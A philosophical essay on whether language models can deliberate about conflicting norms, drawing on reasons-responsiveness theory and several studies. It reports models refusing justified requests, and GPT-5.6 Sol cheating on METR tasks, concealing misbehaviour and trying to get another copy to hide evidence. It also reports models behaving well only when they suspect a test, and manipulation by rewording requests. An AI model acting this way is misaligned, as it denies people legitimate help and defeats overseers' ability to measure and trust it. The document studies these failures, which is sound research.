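A model that revises its credences about the weather only has to make them fit together and fit the evidence. Many agents also have to follow norms that can conflict. A doctor should respect her patient's decisions and prevent harm, but she can't do both if he refuses treatment that would save his life. Companies train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict too, as when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

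Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the usual training doesn't teach models to resolve conflicts between norms. He thinks it gives them shallow dispositions to behave in certain ways instead of a capacity to deliberate about which norm matters more.

### Dispositions that compete

Millière thinks that rewarding a model for the answers people prefer is shallow partly because it hardly changes what the model can do. There is evidence that this training mainly affects the first few words of a reply to a sensitive request. It also generalises only to requests like those in the training data. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably refuse to explain how to build a missile, but it may give way if a harmful request comes with an unfamiliar reason for helping. Millière holds that an ordinary model then follows whichever disposition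 the wording activates more strongly, without weighing helpfulness against harm. Malicious users can exploit this by changing how they word a request.

People can do better because they can reason about conflicts. Millière uses W. D. Ross's distinction between obligations that carry some weight and what someone ought to do all things considered. A promise to meet a friend carries weight, but if someone can prevent a serious accident only by arriving late, she ought to be late. Psychologists often explain such decisions with two kinds of mental process. A fast, automatic one supplies a first response, and a slow, reflective one can override that response after detecting that it conflicts with something else the person accepts.

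The reflective process often fails. People are more likely to stick with their first response if they are short of time, have too much else to think about, are upset or want to make a good impression. Fraudsters who trick employees into revealing confidential information rely on this. But an employee who has time can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether she could help in a safer way. Security training makes her better at noticing the conflict.

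These findings make it plausible that deliberation protects people from manipulation. They don't show how much better people resist it than models do, because the psychologists did not compare the two on the same requests. Part of the difference may come from memory, since a person remembers earlier attempts to trick her and becomes suspicious, while a model often starts each conversation afresh.

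Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like deliberation. Millière's main example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which learned to do this from worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Sometimes its reasoning mentioned a safety concern about a request, but the model still gave a harmful answer. On one test, OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than an ordinary model but still failed 28 per cent of the time.

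Millière holds that genuine deliberation requires a system to detect conflicts between norms, even in new situations, judge how much each norm matters there, and weigh the norms to settle the conflict. The result must control what the system does. R1 was among the best models of its time at general reasoning, so he concludes that skill at reasoning does not automatically bring skill at deliberating about norms. R1 and o1 are old models, but this conclusion doesn't depend on their being the best available.

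### Mechanisms that respond to reasons

Philosophers of moral responsibility have long been interested in whether reasons control what an agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the most influential account is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it is her own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge.

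Fischer and Ravizza focus on the mechanism because of an example by Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Black wants him to do it and would interfere with his thinking if Jones showed any sign of deciding otherwise, but never needs to. Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza explain that the deliberation he actually used could have led him to a different decision if he had had a good enough reason and Black had not been there.

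Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be moderately responsive to reasons. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and there must be at least one possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The mechanism doesn't have to respond to every good reason, since people who do wrong often ignore good reasons and are still rightly blamed. But responding to one reason isn't enough. Someone might refuse to pay $1,000 for a basketball ticket because it is too expensive but be willing to pay $2,000. She responds to a reason in the first case, but no one could make sense of the pattern.

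Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, use this account to explain why some people deserve more blame than others. Marcia is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as she promised. She knows she should have gone, and she would have left her flat to escape a fire or to win a million dollars, so she only just meets the condition. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a favourite film, and much less would have persuaded him to leave. Coates and Swenson measure how responsive an agent is by how different things would have to be before she acted on a good reason. Fleig-Goldstein's idea of meta-reflection similarly measures commitment by the conditions under which an agent gives way.

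Conflicts between norms are useful for testing responsiveness to reasons because a fixed habit and a sensible judgement often produce the same behaviour when only one norm applies. When two norms conflict, a researcher can gradually strengthen the reason on one side and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a woman who has promised to meet a friend passes an injured cyclist. She may reasonably keep walking if he has a scraped knee and stop if he has a broken leg. If she stopped for the knee but not the leg, she would be responding to the weaker reason and ignoring the stronger one.

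Philosophers disagree about whether language models can meet a condition of this kind. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that weak responsiveness is enough and that current models arguably show some, since they must track their users' reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza present weak responsiveness as only a first approximation in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter of their book that develops the moderate version. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that models learn statistical patterns in language and not what the words mean. That argument infers what a system can do from how it was trained, which Millière and Buckner warn against. Researchers can learn more by looking directly for the pattern of responsiveness.

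### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues have done some of this work. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He calls the first two abilities analytical competence and the third practical competence. He thinks the best models are already very good at the analytical part, at least with short written cases. When his group asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of 1,000 such cases, adding irrelevant material made little difference to what the models picked.

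Another experiment, by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, resembles the basketball ticket example. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing something clearly better than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving seven. The models agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times for each pair. A model that prefers saving three lives to saving two should choose saving three over a new museum at least as often as it chooses saving two over the museum.

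The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence on this test, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent. Some of the inconsistencies could be due to chance, because each comparison rested on only 20 choices. Even so, the models were much better at ordering the statements directly than at making choices consistent with that order. They were also more coherent about subjects similar to those their later training probably covered, which fits Millière's claim that this training generalises poorly.

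Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how models respond to rules that don't deserve obedience. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. In a control group, the rule was fair and a model should have refused. In the rest, the rule was unjust, absurd or badly applied, the authority had no right to impose it, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. They tested 18 configurations from seven model families and had GPT-5.4 classify the replies.

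The models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests in which breaking the rule was justified, compared with 4.2 per cent in the control group, so they responded to the difference. But they refused most of the justified requests, even though they considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 per cent of all their replies to such requests. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are largely disconnected from their ability to reason about rules. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the models often recognised a reason without acting on it.

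This may overstate the disconnection. Human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too readily judged that a reply had considered the rule. GPT-5.4 also judged that about 70 per cent of the unhelpful replies mentioned some separate harm, although Pattison and colleagues suspect that this figure is too high. And a model can't check a user's story, so a cautious one might still refuse even if it accepts that the rule would be unjust if the story were true.

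GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7 per cent of the justified requests when it reasoned before answering and 9.9 per cent when it didn't, so extra reasoning did not make it more willing to act on the reasons for helping. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent, but also with 33.5 per cent of the requests it should have refused. The difference of 24.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the average for all the models, so Grok-4 did respond to whether a rule was fair, although it was far too willing to help break fair ones.

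### Persistence at a cost

A system may follow a norm for the wrong reason. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, give the example of a man who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One way to find out why he is there is to send the date to work elsewhere and see if he stays. Another is to make his shifts longer. Even a sincere volunteer will give up eventually, but someone who cares about the work should tolerate longer shifts than someone who doesn't.

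The researchers applied this idea to artificial agents in a simple computer game. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could pick only from shrubs, succeeded in 30 per cent of its attempts and could eat only yellow fruit. The tall agent could not distinguish yellow from red. To help, it had to notice the short agent trying and failing to get a yellow fruit, pick that fruit and drop it for the short agent.

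To make helping harder, the researchers put the red fruit at one end of the game and the yellow fruit at the other, with a desert between them. A tall agent that crossed the desert to help had nothing to eat on the way. The desert was up to 15 squares wide in training and up to 20 in the test, so some test crossings were longer than any the agents had faced before.

The agents learned by meta-reinforcement learning. This trains a network with a memory on many versions of a task, so that it can later adapt to a new version by using what it remembers, without any further change to its connections. Mao and colleagues emphasise that the method is generic and has no part dedicated to morality. They did, however, change what the tall agent found rewarding:

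adjusted reward = own reward − β × (own recent total − short agent's recent total)

The subtraction applies only when the tall agent is ahead. If its recent total is 10 and the short agent's is 2, a tall agent with β = 0.75 loses 6 units of reward, one with β = 0.5 loses 4, and one with β = 0.25 loses 2. The researchers trained one tall agent with each of these values. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping once it took any additional effort.

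They drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because an agent that persists in everything would also have persisted in helping. They had planned to compare helping with a morally neutral behaviour, which a well-motivated agent should give up more readily as it required more sacrifice, but had not yet done so. They also doubted that the agents would act differently if the short agent disappeared altogether, and an agent that kept dropping fruit with nobody there would not be responding to anyone's need.

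Even if the experiment had included the missing comparison, it would not have shown that general-purpose learning can produce concern for others, because the researchers put that concern into the reward, much as evolution might make company rewarding for an animal. The agents learned how to act on it. The results still suggest that a general learner with an unselfish source of reward can extend what it has learned to unfamiliar costs.

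### Cheating and awareness of tests

Following the rules of a task can also put a system at a disadvantage, because breaking them may be the easiest way to get a good score. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

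METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete was about 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures, as they usually do, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

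Cheating is some evidence that the model was only weakly committed to the rules of the tasks, but it may not always have understood them as rules. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Researchers could separate the two explanations by stating the prohibition very clearly and then making the tasks gradually harder to solve honestly. A model that had misunderstood the rules should stop cheating once they were clear. A weakly committed model would probably start again as the tasks got harder.

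Like the dogs that left food alone when somebody was watching, a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI in which this was a serious problem. The researchers wanted to reduce covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, which might be early signs of a model secretly pursuing its own goals. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting.

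The training seemed to work very well. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The researchers used 26 evaluations, according to their post, which has the same title as Apollo's. But a few serious failures remained, and models had become better at recognising when researchers were testing them.

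An extreme, invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly 13 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If training's only effect were to make it suspect a test in 97 per cent of the evaluations, the measured rate would fall to 0.03 × 13, or about 0.4 per cent. The model would still act covertly 13 per cent of the time outside the laboratory if nothing there made it suspicious. The real improvement probably came partly from greater suspicion and partly from a real change in behaviour, but the overall rates alone can't show how much of it would remain when the model believed nobody was testing it.

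Both good and bad behaviour in a test can therefore be hard to interpret. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Yet METR found it somewhat reassuring that these tendencies were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

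### Whether a learner can learn to deliberate

The best reply to Millière is that people also yield to pressure, and that whatever ability they have to resist it may come from the same general kinds of learning that he finds inadequate in models. He accepts that people fail, but says they do so when something interferes with their deliberation, such as time pressure or an overloaded mind, which an AI system need not suffer from. But models have similar limits, such as the short replies that kept one of Lee's models from correcting many of its mistakes.

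On the second point, Millière agrees with more of the reply than his title suggests. He says people get better at handling conflicts through practice and training, and he doesn't claim they need an inherited faculty for it. He objects to rewarding particular answers to particular requests. A training method could instead reward noticing a conflict and weighing the norms, as a teacher might praise a child for checking her sum as well as for getting it right.

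OpenAI attempts this with deliberative alignment, a method it also used in the study with Apollo. The model first learns to refer to the relevant policies in its reasoning, and then reinforcement learning improves how it reasons about them. Millière reports that the method made o1 less likely both to give harmful answers and to refuse legitimate requests. Improving both is more impressive than improving only one, because it requires the model to better distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Making the model more cautious would reduce harmful answers but increase needless refusals.

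The method used general-purpose learning and no inherited faculty for norms. But people wrote the policies, so the model didn't have to discover what mattered, and o1 remained vulnerable to manipulation. Extra reasoning also didn't make GPT-5.4 more helpful with unjust rules, which is a further reason for doubt. Lazar suspects, however, that the models refuse so much because of OpenAI's instructions and not because they lack ability. If he is right, different training should change how they behave. Millière's argument therefore counts strongly against some ways of training models, but much less against the possibility that a general learner could come to deliberate.

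### Reasons for action and reasons for belief

Most of this evidence concerns moral norms and the rules of tasks, and a system can break those without being irrational. On Millar's account, intending an end commits an agent to the necessary means. Cheating may be an effective means of getting a high score, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was aiming for one, it may have reasoned quite well about how to get it.

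The requirement of an understandable pattern applies more directly to beliefs. Better evidence should change a belief more than worse evidence, just as a higher price should put off a buyer more than a lower one. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma gave more weight to better advisers but still changed its answers too easily, so a system can show a sensible pattern and still follow the norm poorly.

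Burdens and rewards can be good reasons to act or stop acting, but they aren't good reasons to believe something. A volunteer may reasonably go home when her shift becomes long enough. But if someone offers her $1,000 to believe that it is raining, the money is no evidence of rain. She might say that it is raining, but she can't reasonably come to believe it because of the offer. She can still reasonably decide not to go outside and check, since that takes time. A test of commitment to norms of belief should therefore distinguish how much effort a system puts into finding evidence from what it concludes from the evidence it has. If finding evidence takes more effort, the system may reasonably look for less of it, but it should still draw the same conclusions from the evidence it has.

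A model has some reason to check an answer more carefully if a mistake would matter, but whether anyone will mark the answer doesn't change what the evidence supports. To test whether being watched affects a model's conclusions, researchers could give it the same evidence twice, once with a note saying an expert will review its conclusion and once with a note saying nobody will. They would need to make the second note believable, which may be difficult with models that are good at recognising tests.
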